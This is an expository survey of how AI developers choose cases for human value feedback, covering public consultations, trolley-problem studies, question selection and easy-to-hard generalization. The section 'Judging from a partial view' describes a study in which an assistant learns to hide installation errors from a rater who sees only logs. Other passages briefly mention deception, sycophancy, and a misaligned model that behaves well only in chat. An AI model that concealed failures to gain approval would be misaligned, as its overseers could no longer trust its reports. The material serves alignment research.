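Zhang and colleagues list other limits. The values came from Claude's conversations, so those that Claude expresses most are overrepresented. Models refused to write many requests about biological and chemical dangers, so these topics are underrepresented. Differences between models can also come from their training data, so the study can't show that gaps in the specification caused the differences. They suggest collecting human feedback on the scenarios next.

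### Making sure the conflict is real

Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, start from a shorter list of values that the developer supplies. Their tool, ConflictScope, generates scenarios in which two of the values conflict and has a model write what the user would say. It then ranks the values according to which ones the tested model supports in its free-text responses. Ten values make only 45 pairs, so a developer could collect many cases for each pair, whereas most pairs never came up in Zhang and colleagues' random sample.

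A list can also come from psychology. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) takes 12 pairs of conflicting values from Schwartz's theory of basic human values and writes three scenarios for each pair, one each from public life, work and personal life. Using several settings helps separate a general priority from one that holds only in some of them. Someone may, for example, put loyalty above fairness among friends but not when hiring.

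A generated conflict is worth a person's time only if it could plausibly happen and no response would satisfy both values. The second condition is easy to miss. In one request from *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) that sets helpfulness against harmlessness, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest above the front door tonight. A response could serve both values fairly well by explaining how to do it with protective clothing or by recommending a pest controller. In one set of experiments, the judge found only 45.6 percent of 21,600 responses to such requests decisive. A developer can check whether a compromise exists by asking a model for the best one it can find and having a few people rate it. If nearly all of them are happy with it, the case doesn't show which value should take priority.

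Models can also avoid choosing by asking a question. On 100 value-conflict items in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro complied fully every time and Claude Opus 4.7 only 35 times. Almost all of the gap came from Opus asking the user to clarify, which it did on 60 items. A high disagreement score on such items might reflect differences in how often models ask questions more than differences in their values. The developer could include a clarifying question among the responses people judge, since they may want the model to ask one, but should then also ask them what the model should do once the user has answered.

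Liu, Ghate and colleagues found that when models wrote free text instead of picking from a list, they favored protective values such as harmlessness less and personal values such as user autonomy more. People judging how a model resolves a conflict should therefore see the responses it would actually write.

### Putting contested cases to the public

After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had 43,960 requests that divided the twelve models. Having 17 people judge each one would take about 750,000 judgments. Public consultations are much smaller. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts.

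OpenAI selected the prompts in advance and aimed them at situations where the ideal behavior might be subjective. Each prompt came with four responses, one from GPT-4o and three written to represent different realistic opinions about the best answer. Participants ranked the responses, explained their ranking, and scored criteria that OpenAI had prepared. They could also add their own criteria. This design makes the conflict between values visible, whereas four responses from the same model might all have favored the same value.

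The participants did not read the specification. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the specification. The participants agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

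The 80 percent figure depends on the mix of prompts. If agreement were 90 percent on honesty prompts and 60 percent on political prompts, the average would be 80 percent with twice as many honesty prompts and 70 percent with twice as many political ones. The figure also depends on the ranking model, which had already been trained on human preferences. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text of the specification.

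OpenAI then looked for changes to the specification that would bring it closer to people's rankings. In one approach, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the feedback and proposed changes, which a model checked against people's explanations. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated approach missed this inference.

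OpenAI adopted some proposals and set others aside. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, the specification had allowed "general persuasive political content" and now allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic or politician. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not adopt two proposals with substantial support. OpenAI rejected political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of mass targeting, and it postponed erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

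These refusals show a limit of judging one prompt at a time. A participant may find a single tailored political message harmless, but the danger comes from millions of such messages. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged the responses without weighing such tradeoffs, for example by considering erotica without considering children's safety. If the prompt had come from a campaign that wanted a different message for every voter in a state, participants could at least have considered the wider consequence.

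### Finding out why people disagree

A ranking shows which response a person prefers but not which value decided the preference. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria that participants in OpenAI's study had scored and written. The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (the response should avoid this) to 10 (the response should do this).

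One prompt is a question about the economic advantages of polygyny, marriage to several wives, in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the response to cover only the economics, without moral or religious comment. Others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or point out the drawbacks for women. A developer who saw only the rankings might have attributed the differences to length or tone.

The full version of the dataset keeps all these criteria, and a response's score is

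$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{criteria met}} \bar r_i \, n_i^{1/4},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of criterion $i$, $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it and $M$ is the highest total any response could achieve. Nobody else saw a criterion that a participant wrote, so $n_i = 1$ for those. One that its author rated 10 therefore counts as much as a prepared criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average. This gives strong minority views a real influence, though it also rewards anyone who exaggerates.

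A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict. It tends to reflect the dominant view, and conflicts are not always easy to remove. For example, when a parent wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one criterion is that the response keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions, and another is that it affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many parents would not consider a response neutral if it affirmed this.

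To validate the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 297 of them new, to rank responses to 140 of the prompts. Each person compared the crowd's original favorite with two rewrites, one guided by the criteria and one by general helpfulness and clarity. People preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on 75 percent of pairs with the full version and 76 percent with the short version.

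The gap between these figures is to be expected in contested cases. If 62 percent of people prefer the first response, a score that always picks it matches the majority every time but matches individuals only 62 percent of the time. No single score can do better, so accuracy may be low because people disagree, not because the criteria are wrong. However, the 140 prompts came from the original study, so the result is not evidence about prompts for which nobody had written criteria.

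Contested cases also need more people per case than ordinary ones. CoVal has about 17 participants per prompt. If 60 percent of the public favors one response, a random sample of 17 will show a majority for the other about one time in five. Spreading answers thinly over many prompts worked for Hou and colleagues' mathematics questions, but it would not work here, because one opinion on each of 17,000 prompts couldn't show which prompts divide people.

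### Who chooses what people are asked

According to Hitzig and colleagues, OpenAI based the prompts in its study on 12 principles in the specification that it thought could plausibly be subjective, including "be empathetic", "stay in bounds" and "assume an objective point of view". The list does not include the chain of command, the rules that determine whose instructions prevail when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things. Some members of the public might regard these rules as the most contestable part of the document, but the study included no cases about them.

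OpenAI acknowledges this problem, listing among the study's limitations that "the prompts we pre-selected for input shaped the feedback". Recruiting more participants would not help, because their answers to the same prompts would still not show what they think about situations the prompts left out.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let participants choose what to discuss with language models. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations. Two could be about anything, two had to be about the person's values, and two had to be about something controversial in their community or country. Participants wrote the opening message, rated replies from up to four models and continued with their favorite. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

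The instructions had a strong effect on what people raised. When asked for something controversial, people discussed abortion, gender and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but when invited to talk about anything, they discussed recipes, travel and popular culture. A developer who simply collected ordinary conversations would therefore find relatively few value conflicts. Topics also varied with who took part. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and people in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. If most participants come from the United States, the topics will partly reflect American concerns, even though nobody at the company chose them.

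The topics also changed the results. The small open model zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations but not in open-ended ones, while claude-2 did the reverse. Depending on the topics chosen, a developer could reach opposite conclusions about which behavior people prefer.

Free choice has a cost, which Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. It complicates controlled comparisons, because people who discuss different things also rate different replies. In one cluster of nearly identical messages, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had all asked whether God exists, and here the researchers could compare preferences directly. For most messages there was no such group. OpenAI's study has the opposite strengths and weaknesses:

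| | OpenAI's study and CoVal | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | the developer, with a language model | the participants |
| People per prompt | about 17 | usually one |
| Can show how far people disagree on a case | yes | rarely |
| Can reveal a conflict the developer overlooked | only through written comments | yes |

A study could use the two designs in sequence. Some participants would write prompts about conflicts that matter to them, and a larger group would judge a sample of these alongside the developer's own prompts. The developer would still have to remove duplicates and nonsense, but could publish what it removed and why. Participants are unlikely to think of conflicts that arise only in long tasks with software tools, so experts and generators would still have to supply those.

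### Cases or principles

Researchers can instead ask people for general principles, without presenting cases. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had 1,002 American adults write and vote on rules for a chatbot. They then trained a model with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges and revises its own responses to follow a written list of principles.

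Participants saw statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" and could agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers had supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. The researchers think these 21 made little difference to the outcome, since 275 statements remained after moderation.

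The researchers also shaped the agenda through moderation, removing "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. An agent that can send email could report illegal activity, so a developer who repeated the exercise today would have good reason to keep the statement.

To choose among the rest, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns and multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

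$$\text{consensus}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The cutoff was 0.723. A statement passes with a score of 0.74 if 86 percent of each group supports it. It fails with a score of 0.69 if 98 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other support it, even though that is 84 percent of people overall when the groups are the same size. This scoring partly answers Caputo's objection that the process amounts to majority rule, since a large group can't simply outvote a small one. But it also discards the statements on which the groups differ, so the final list gives the least guidance on the most divisive questions.

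Even principles that everyone accepts can conflict. The starting statements also included "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Someone can agree with this and with the statement about being helpful, but their votes don't show what the model should do when a novelist wants dialogue for a racist character. OpenAI makes the same point when it calls "be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". PRISM provides some evidence that abstract views are a weak guide to choices. Participants said beforehand how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were, but their answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for choosing a reply. Kirk and colleagues caution that the task's design may explain part of this.

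Defenders of principles can reply that a ruling on one case doesn't settle the next. People may agree that the model should write the novelist's dialogue and still disagree about a comedian's sketch. Somebody has to generalize from the cases, and OpenAI concedes that deciding whether comments on a conversation support a broader rule "is not an exact science". OpenAI did not ask participants afterward whether the new wording matched what they meant. With principles, people vote on something close to the text the model trains on. Caputo adds that the public can read and debate a list of principles far more easily than thousands of choices by anonymous raters.

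Supporters of cases can answer that people can give reasons along with their rulings, as CoVal's participants did, and that these reasons make it easier to extend a ruling to new cases. They can also say that a readable principle may have little effect on a model's behavior. *C3AI* (2025) reports earlier research finding that a few general principles can produce a fairly harmless model but that specific ones are better for steering details of behavior. It adds that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle. Huang and colleagues' model, trained on the public's principles, showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own and did equally well on language and mathematics, but they too did not directly measure whether it followed the public's principles.

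A developer could also ask people to rank the principles by priority. Liu, Ghate and colleagues put a detailed ordering of values in a model's instructions, which brought its behavior 14 percent closer to the intended ranking, a moderate gain. But a fixed ranking doesn't allow for priorities that change with the situation. Most people would put honesty above kindness when a patient asks about test results, but perhaps not when a child asks about a drawing.

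Cases are therefore better than statements for learning which value should prevail, though statements are better for learning which values people want considered. Expert-led collections such as Case Repositories already combine cases with the considerations that matter in them, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed both model behavior and proposed rules. A fuller process would begin with principles that people propose, generate cases in which two popular principles conflict, and collect people's rulings and reasons. The developer would then draft a rule and show it to the participants, along with several new cases that it decides. If participants endorsed the rule but rejected its result in one of those cases, the developer would ask about that case next.

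## Choosing situations people can judge

The situation that would teach a system the most may also be one that people judge badly. Suppose a yes-or-no question divides the possible reward functions into two equally likely halves. If people answer correctly with probability $a$ and their mistakes are random, the information in one answer is

$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a) \text{ bits.}$$

"Correctly" here means in line with what the person would want if they fully understood the situation.

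| Answers that are correct | Information per answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

An easier question that splits the reward functions three to one gives 0.81 bits if people always answer correctly. If they answer correctly 95 percent of the time, it gives 0.56 bits, twice as much as a question that splits the reward functions evenly but that people answer correctly 80 percent of the time.

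Systematic mistakes can lead the system to learn the wrong answer, while random mistakes slow its learning. Suppose the system assumes that people are right 80 percent of the time, so each answer shifts the odds by a factor of four. If people are right only 40 percent of the time, ten answers will typically include six wrong ones and four right ones. The system then gives odds of 16 to 1 in favor of the wrong half, and further answers make it more confident.

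In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second is equally likely to be ideal, a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the range in half, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. They prove that a selection rule popular at the time gives its highest score to a question that shows the same movement twice. Information gain gives that question a score of zero, because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier, both in simulations (15 people) and with a real robot (12 people). In the simulations, they also preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions.

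This works when people make mistakes because the options are almost equally good. But people also make mistakes when one option is much better, and a selection rule that doesn't model those mistakes may rank those situations first.

### Imagined and real choices

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) tested 192 students on a real version of the trolley problem. Each student saw one cage with five mice and another with one. The five mice would receive a painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the one. (No mouse received a shock, but the students didn't know that beforehand.) Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do. Of the students who read the description, 34 percent said they would not press the button, while 16 percent of those facing real mice did not press it. If the groups were otherwise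 alike, at least 18 percent of people would choose differently depending on whether the mice were real.

The students had also rated ten imagined dilemmas. Their ratings predicted the choice about imagined mice but not the choice about real ones, although they predicted how much doubt and discomfort people felt. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, object that the experimenters did not ask whether redirecting the shock was morally appropriate in either version of the mouse dilemma, which matters because people can believe an act is right and still not do it.

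A later experiment with 794 people, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used real shocks to human volunteers, and in this one people's answers to imagined dilemmas moderately predicted their real choices. Participants faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mainly to share the pain fairly. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, reports that some participants had other reasons, such as thinking that two people who suffer together are better off than one who suffers alone.

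Neither of the two moral rules in the trolley example includes such reasons. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that a choice doesn't reveal the rule behind it unless people use only those two rules and never make mistakes. The 16 percent who left the five real mice to be shocked may have objected to causing harm. Or everyone may have wanted to minimize harm, and those 16 percent may have frozen while the timer ran.

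Economists have found a similar gap, which they call hypothetical bias. People tend to say they would pay more for something, such as a cleaner river, than they actually pay when the money is real. Someone who rates an AI system's caution in a survey likewise doesn't have to wait while it double-checks everything. A developer can reduce this problem by including the delay in the comparison, or by having participants use an assistant that behaves the way they chose.

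The real choice isn't always the better guide, though. Bostyn et al. cite an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people were more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real than when they only imagined it. In that case, most people would presumably want an AI system to follow the imagined answer. In the mouse experiment it is less clear which answer to follow, because the imagined one may reflect inexperience or a wish to look good.

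### Wording, order and setting

*Virtual Morality* recounts that most people approve of diverting a train so that it kills one worker instead of five, but disapprove of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the train. People who judge the footbridge case first tend to be less willing to divert the train afterwards. If a developer always shows the cases in the same order, that order will affect every answer. Randomizing the order keeps it from favoring one case overall, but each person's answers still depend on the order they saw.

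The setting of a dilemma can also affect how people judge it. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, examined an earlier finding that people judge an act in the trolley problem differently depending on the role of the person who acts. The effect reversed when they moved the dilemma to a more familiar setting. A developer who used the trolley version to decide how an AI's role should affect its behavior might have reached the opposite conclusion from the familiar version.

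But not every such difference is a mistake. Pushing someone may be worse than pulling a lever, and if it is, a system that ignored the difference would be wrong. The developer can reasonably treat a changed answer as noise if only the order or a synonym changed. But if the act changed, the developer should ask people whether the difference matters to them, because that is part of what the system has to learn.

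### Judging from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI assistant that installs software while the person rating it sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it 0, a failure with a visible error −5 and a hidden failure −6. Half of all attempts succeed, and the log shows every success. An empty log means that the assistant either skipped the installation or hid a failure, and the person thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it hid one.

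| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the person sees it |
|---|---|---|
| installs and leaves errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this person's answers teaches the assistant to hide errors. To prevent that, the person would have to believe that more than 83 percent of empty logs meant a hidden failure.

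Too much suspicion causes a different mistake. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the assistant should skip the installation. But a person who is 90 percent sure that an empty log hides a failure will value skipping at −5.4, which is lower than the −3.9 average for a visible attempt. Training then favors a pointless attempt that looks honest.

Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such feedback favors a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy must make people overestimate its results more, sacrifice value to stop them from underestimating its results, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, so asking more questions would not help.

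They then gave the learning algorithm a correct model of what a simulated person believed. With this model, the algorithm found the best policy in three of four small tests that standard training had failed, although they attributed one of the three successes to luck. Some ambiguity can remain even with a perfect model of the person. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no answer can show how much the person minds that setting when nothing goes wrong.

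The developer can choose situations that resolve this ambiguity. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes evaluators who watched a video of a robot hand and thought the hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball. The paper proposes treating the feedback as a judgment of what people believed had happened. According to the paper, this removes the ambiguity if people's beliefs, across all the observations, cover the combinations of features that can occur. This condition resembles the span test for the delivery robot, applied to what people think they saw. A developer could check whether a planned set of videos or logs meets it by asking people to describe what happened before they rate it.

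### Expertise and harm to reviewers

Sometimes people have all the relevant information and still can't judge a situation reliably. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people who have or are studying for a PhD get as many as 40 percent of some specialized physics problems wrong. If yes-or-no judgments were wrong that often, it would take more than 30 of them to provide as much information as one certain answer.

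Training can make such mistakes worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI systems that carry out safety research, where human judgment of the results is often systematically flawed. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are the ones they are least likely to catch. The reviewers' accuracy on earlier outputs therefore overstates how well they will judge later ones.

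Other situations are easy to judge but harmful to look at. Reviewing violent or abusive material day after day can cause lasting distress, and a search for a system's worst failures can produce a lot of it. Bıyık and colleagues let a designer subtract a cost from each question's information gain, and prove that the robot should stop asking when no question's information gain exceeds its cost. Their examples of costs include the time a question takes, but a developer could also count the reviewer's distress.

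Software can sort the obvious cases before a person sees them, and reviewers can work with short summaries, take breaks and decline material. But summaries leave out details, and letting people decline can bias the answers. For example, survivors of abuse may be the most likely to decline questions about how a chatbot should discuss abuse, although their views matter a great deal.

### Better answers and what they cost

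Realistic cases help people engage. Participants in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* judged dilemmas drawn from historic events more plausible than trolley problems and took them more seriously, but spent longer on each one. ReQueST's realism penalty similarly helps keep invented behavior realistic, but it can exclude the rare situations a developer most wants to ask about.

It is hard to tell how much of a change in people's answers comes from realism. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes an experiment in which participants could redirect a loss of meals from five children in a Ugandan orphanage to one, and their choices affected a real donation. More of them redirected the loss than said they would act in a standard trolley problem. But the victims were also children instead of railway workers, and they stood to lose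 meals instead of their lives.

More context can correct misunderstandings, but each added detail narrows what the answer applies to. A judgment about a patient with a named illness, a worried daughter and an appointment tomorrow may apply to few other patients. The developer can include the details that might change the answer and vary them across cases.

Whether to give people more time depends on the kind of mistake they make. Suppose people are right 70 percent of the time after one minute and 90 percent after ten. A quick answer gives 0.12 bits of information and a slow one 0.53, so quick answers provide more than twice as much information per minute. If the mistakes are random, the developer should collect many quick answers. If people misread the case in the same way, more quick answers will repeat the mistake, so the developer should give people time to deliberate.

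Expert judges help with factual questions. A doctor can say which advice is dangerous, but has no special authority over how much risk a patient should accept. A developer could have experts explain the likely consequences of each response and let the public choose between them. Experts are expensive, though, and their explanations can influence the public's choice.

An AI assistant can also point out a deleted file on page 80 of a log or set out the case against each response. Some methods split a difficult judgment into smaller ones that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues caution that some of the smaller judgments will still be difficult, and that combining them is hard when their errors are related. They also expect that better interfaces, careful selection of judges and structured deliberation will not be enough for the hardest tasks. People may also adopt the assistant's opinion,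 so it makes sense to record their answers before and after they see its advice.

Asking the same person again in a slightly changed setting helps to estimate reliability. If the person is right with probability $a$ each time and the mistakes are independent, the two answers agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

An agreement rate of 68 percent therefore implies 80 percent accuracy. But someone who makes the same mistake both times will look perfectly reliable. People can also change their answers deliberately. If we applied the formula to the human-shock experiment, where a third of the participants switched, we would estimate that they were right 79 percent of the time. But many had switched because someone had already suffered. The developer should ask people why they changed their answer before treating the change as an error.

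### Learning from easy situations

A developer could instead ask only about situations that people judge reliably and count on the system to extend the lesson to harder ones. In 2024, experiments on questions with known answers made this look promising. Hase and colleagues measured accuracy on hard questions and calculated

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Untrained}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Untrained}},$$

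where Easy and Hard are the scores after training on easy and on hard questions. If an untrained model scores 50 percent, training on hard questions raises this to 60 and training on easy ones to 58, the easy questions recover 80 percent of the gap.

On science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, Llama 2, an open model, usually recovered 70 to 100 percent of the gap, often with eight or ten easy examples in its prompt. Easy examples worked better than hard ones when 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard labels were wrong. But easy examples helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74 percent of the gap and third-grade examples 57 percent. Hase and colleagues think the examples mainly drew out knowledge the model already had.

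In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to reward models. They trained one on the three easiest levels of a mathematics dataset and used it to score solutions at all five, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A small language model trained on these scores solved 34.0 percent of the test problems. Models of the same size trained to imitate solutions from every level solved at most 31.4 percent on the first attempt. A larger model solved 52.5 percent when the reward model helped choose among 1,024 attempts. The scores are low by current standards, and nearly half of the test problems came from the easier levels. Still, the experiment showed that a reward model could be useful on problems harder than any it was trained on.

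Later results were less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the test results of thousands of language models to sort the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty. They then trained models on one level at a time. The models improved most on neighboring levels, and on levels far from the one they had trained on, they sometimes did worse than without training. These models learned by imitating answers, so the result doesn't directly contradict Sun and colleagues' finding about reward models.

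Kordi and colleagues also found that human ratings of difficulty were only weakly related to what was difficult for models. This is partly helpful for collecting feedback, because some situations will be easy for people to judge but hard for the system. In those situations, people can give reliable answers without restricting training to what the system already handles well.

Other work suggests that the form of the training matters as well as its difficulty:

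- In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most training methods carried over from easy to hard versions of a task. When the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the benefit was almost zero or even negative.
- *MetaLint* (2025) trained a model to find code that broke simple written rules, then tested it on harder rules. A model that trained on the same 50,000 examples without the rules detected none of the harder violations.
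- *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) taught models mathematics with feedback from a stronger model. Those that saw only very easy or very hard problems generally did worse than those that saw a diverse mix.

The *MetaLint* result suggests collecting people's reasons along with their answers to easy cases, since a reason can apply where the example does not.

### Why values may be different

A hard value judgment may depend on something that no easy case settles, whereas a long arithmetic problem follows the same rules as a short one. In the example of the clumsy funeral poem, a system could learn everyone's answers to cases A and B perfectly and still have no basis for choosing in case C. Cases like C are hard because people weigh the values differently, so a developer who removes every hard case also removes the evidence of how people weigh them.

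A language model might fill the gap with what it has read about how people resolve such conflicts. This would be like the knowledge that easy examples drew out in Hase and colleagues' experiments. But a contested case may have no single right answer, and models have tended to settle on one verdict where people were evenly split.

Asking people easy questions is more promising when the hard situations are hard only because they are long or technical. Most people can easily say that an assistant should not delete family photos that have no backup. The system then has to recognize the same act at step 30 of a long task, which may be easier for it than for a person reading the log. This can still fail if the task looks too different from the question people answered. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard RLHF made a misaligned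 model behave well in chat tests but not when it acted as an agent.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well training carries over to a task that nobody can evaluate. Hase and colleagues' formula, for example, needs scores on hard questions, so they could use only questions that people had already answered reliably. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) treat alignment as the question of whether success on the requirements used in training extends to requirements the system has not encountered. They work out how much independent evaluation would provide rigorous evidence of this, but leave open when such learning will succeed and how to choose requirements that capture what people want.

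Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. Researchers would give the non-experts different kinds of help and use the experts' answers to measure how much each kind improved the non-experts' judgments. A developer could make a similar comparison for values. It would train a system on quick judgments of easy cases, then compare the system's choices in hard cases with those of a panel that had full information and several days to deliberate. If the panel still disagreed, there would be no correct answer to score against, but the developer could check whether a substantial share of the panel accepted the system's choice.

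## Testing whether the feedback carries over

Suppose the delivery robot's developer has 1,000 answers about grass and paving, trains a reward model on 800 of them and finds that it predicts the other 200 perfectly. None of the questions involved a sleeping person, so the model would have scored just as well with any value of $w$, the penalty for waking someone. A random test from the same pool only shows that the system can handle the kinds of questions people have already answered.

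Holding out a whole kind of situation, such as every question set at a railway station, is more informative. With six kinds in the pool, the developer can train on five, test on the sixth and repeat this for each kind. The average result gives an idea of how well the system will do on a kind that nobody asked about. The developer can then train the final system on all six, but needs a seventh kind, not used in training, to test it.

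How to interpret a bad result depends on what was new in the test. If the training questions covered rain and sleepers separately and the test combines them, the answers contained most of what the robot needed, so the fault probably lies in the selection or the training. If no training question had a sleeper in it, no robot could have learned $w$ from the answers, and the developer can only check whether the robot notices that the situation is unfamiliar and slows down or asks. HSCOT's near-zero regret on held-out maps came from an easier test than either of these, because the maps had new layouts of the same types of terrain.

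### Comparing with random selection

A good score on held-out kinds doesn't show that careful selection caused it. The developer should train a second system on questions picked at random from the same pool, matching the two sets by people's time or pay rather than by number of questions. If a selected question takes three minutes to answer and a random one takes one minute, the fair comparison for 1,000 selected questions is 3,000 random ones. This comparison is worth making because three established selection rules did worse than random choice when Melikidze and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the resulting data.

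The developer should test the policy's behavior as well as the reward model's accuracy. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one response in a hundred, and the system picks the highest-scoring of 64 responses. Those 64 will include at least one overrated response 47 percent of the time, and the system will then probably pick one. The same answers can also produce a good policy but a poor reward model, as they did with one of the rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested.

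Both systems need several training runs with different random seeds. If results have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a 4-point lead could easily be due to chance. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 1.9 points.

New people matter as much as new seeds, because answers from one person tend to resemble each other. If $n$ answers come from people who each gave $m$, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, an average over them is only as precise as one over

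$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With $\rho = 0.1$, 1,000 answers from 20 people are worth about 170 independent ones, while 1,000 answers from 200 people are worth about 710. If the same 20 people also answer the test questions, the developer may find that the system has learned their preferences without finding out whether anyone else shares them.

A test can vary the conversation format and the model as well as the situations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop fixes for ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents improved their fixes by repeatedly checking them on public benchmarks. The researchers then tested the best fixes on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations run by Petri, and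 on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over to all three.

### A short test that certifies agreement

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for something like a driving test, a small set of questions that shows whether any given robot agrees with a person. The person already has a reward function $R$, and it is the robot that answers. Its policy $\pi'$ counts as aligned to within $\epsilon$ if

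$$V^{*}_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

so that from any starting point it loses at most $\epsilon$ compared with the best policy. The aim is to find the shortest test that passes aligned robots and fails the others, with error rates the tester chooses in advance.

Watching what a robot does can never prove exact agreement. A robot that chooses at random between a right and a wrong action will choose correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million tries, and a longer test makes this rarer but never impossible.

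Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the robot is rational, meaning it always takes the best action under some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. For each pair of a best action and a worse one, they calculate the difference between the features that follow from each. These differences form the rows of a matrix $\Delta$, and a robot with weights $w'$ is exactly aligned if every entry of $\Delta w'$ is positive. Many rows are usually redundant, so the test can be short.

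Suppose the delivery robot will only ever face four choices. Here $g$ and $w$ are the robot's own costs for crossing grass and waking someone, in minutes:

| Choice | Owner prefers | The robot agrees if |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes on paving, or 6 across grass | paving | $g > 4$ |
| 8 minutes on paving, or 6 across grass | paving | $g > 2$ |
| 20 minutes on paving, or 6 across grass | grass | $g < 14$ |
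| 10 minutes on a quiet path, or 6 past a sleeper | the quiet path | $w > 4$ |

Any robot that meets the first condition also meets the second, so three questions are enough. A robot with $g = 5$ and $w = 30$ would pass even if the owner's costs were 10 and 8, because it would make all four choices as the owner would. The certificate covers only these four choices. The inequalities are strict because a robot that finds two options equally good might take either one.

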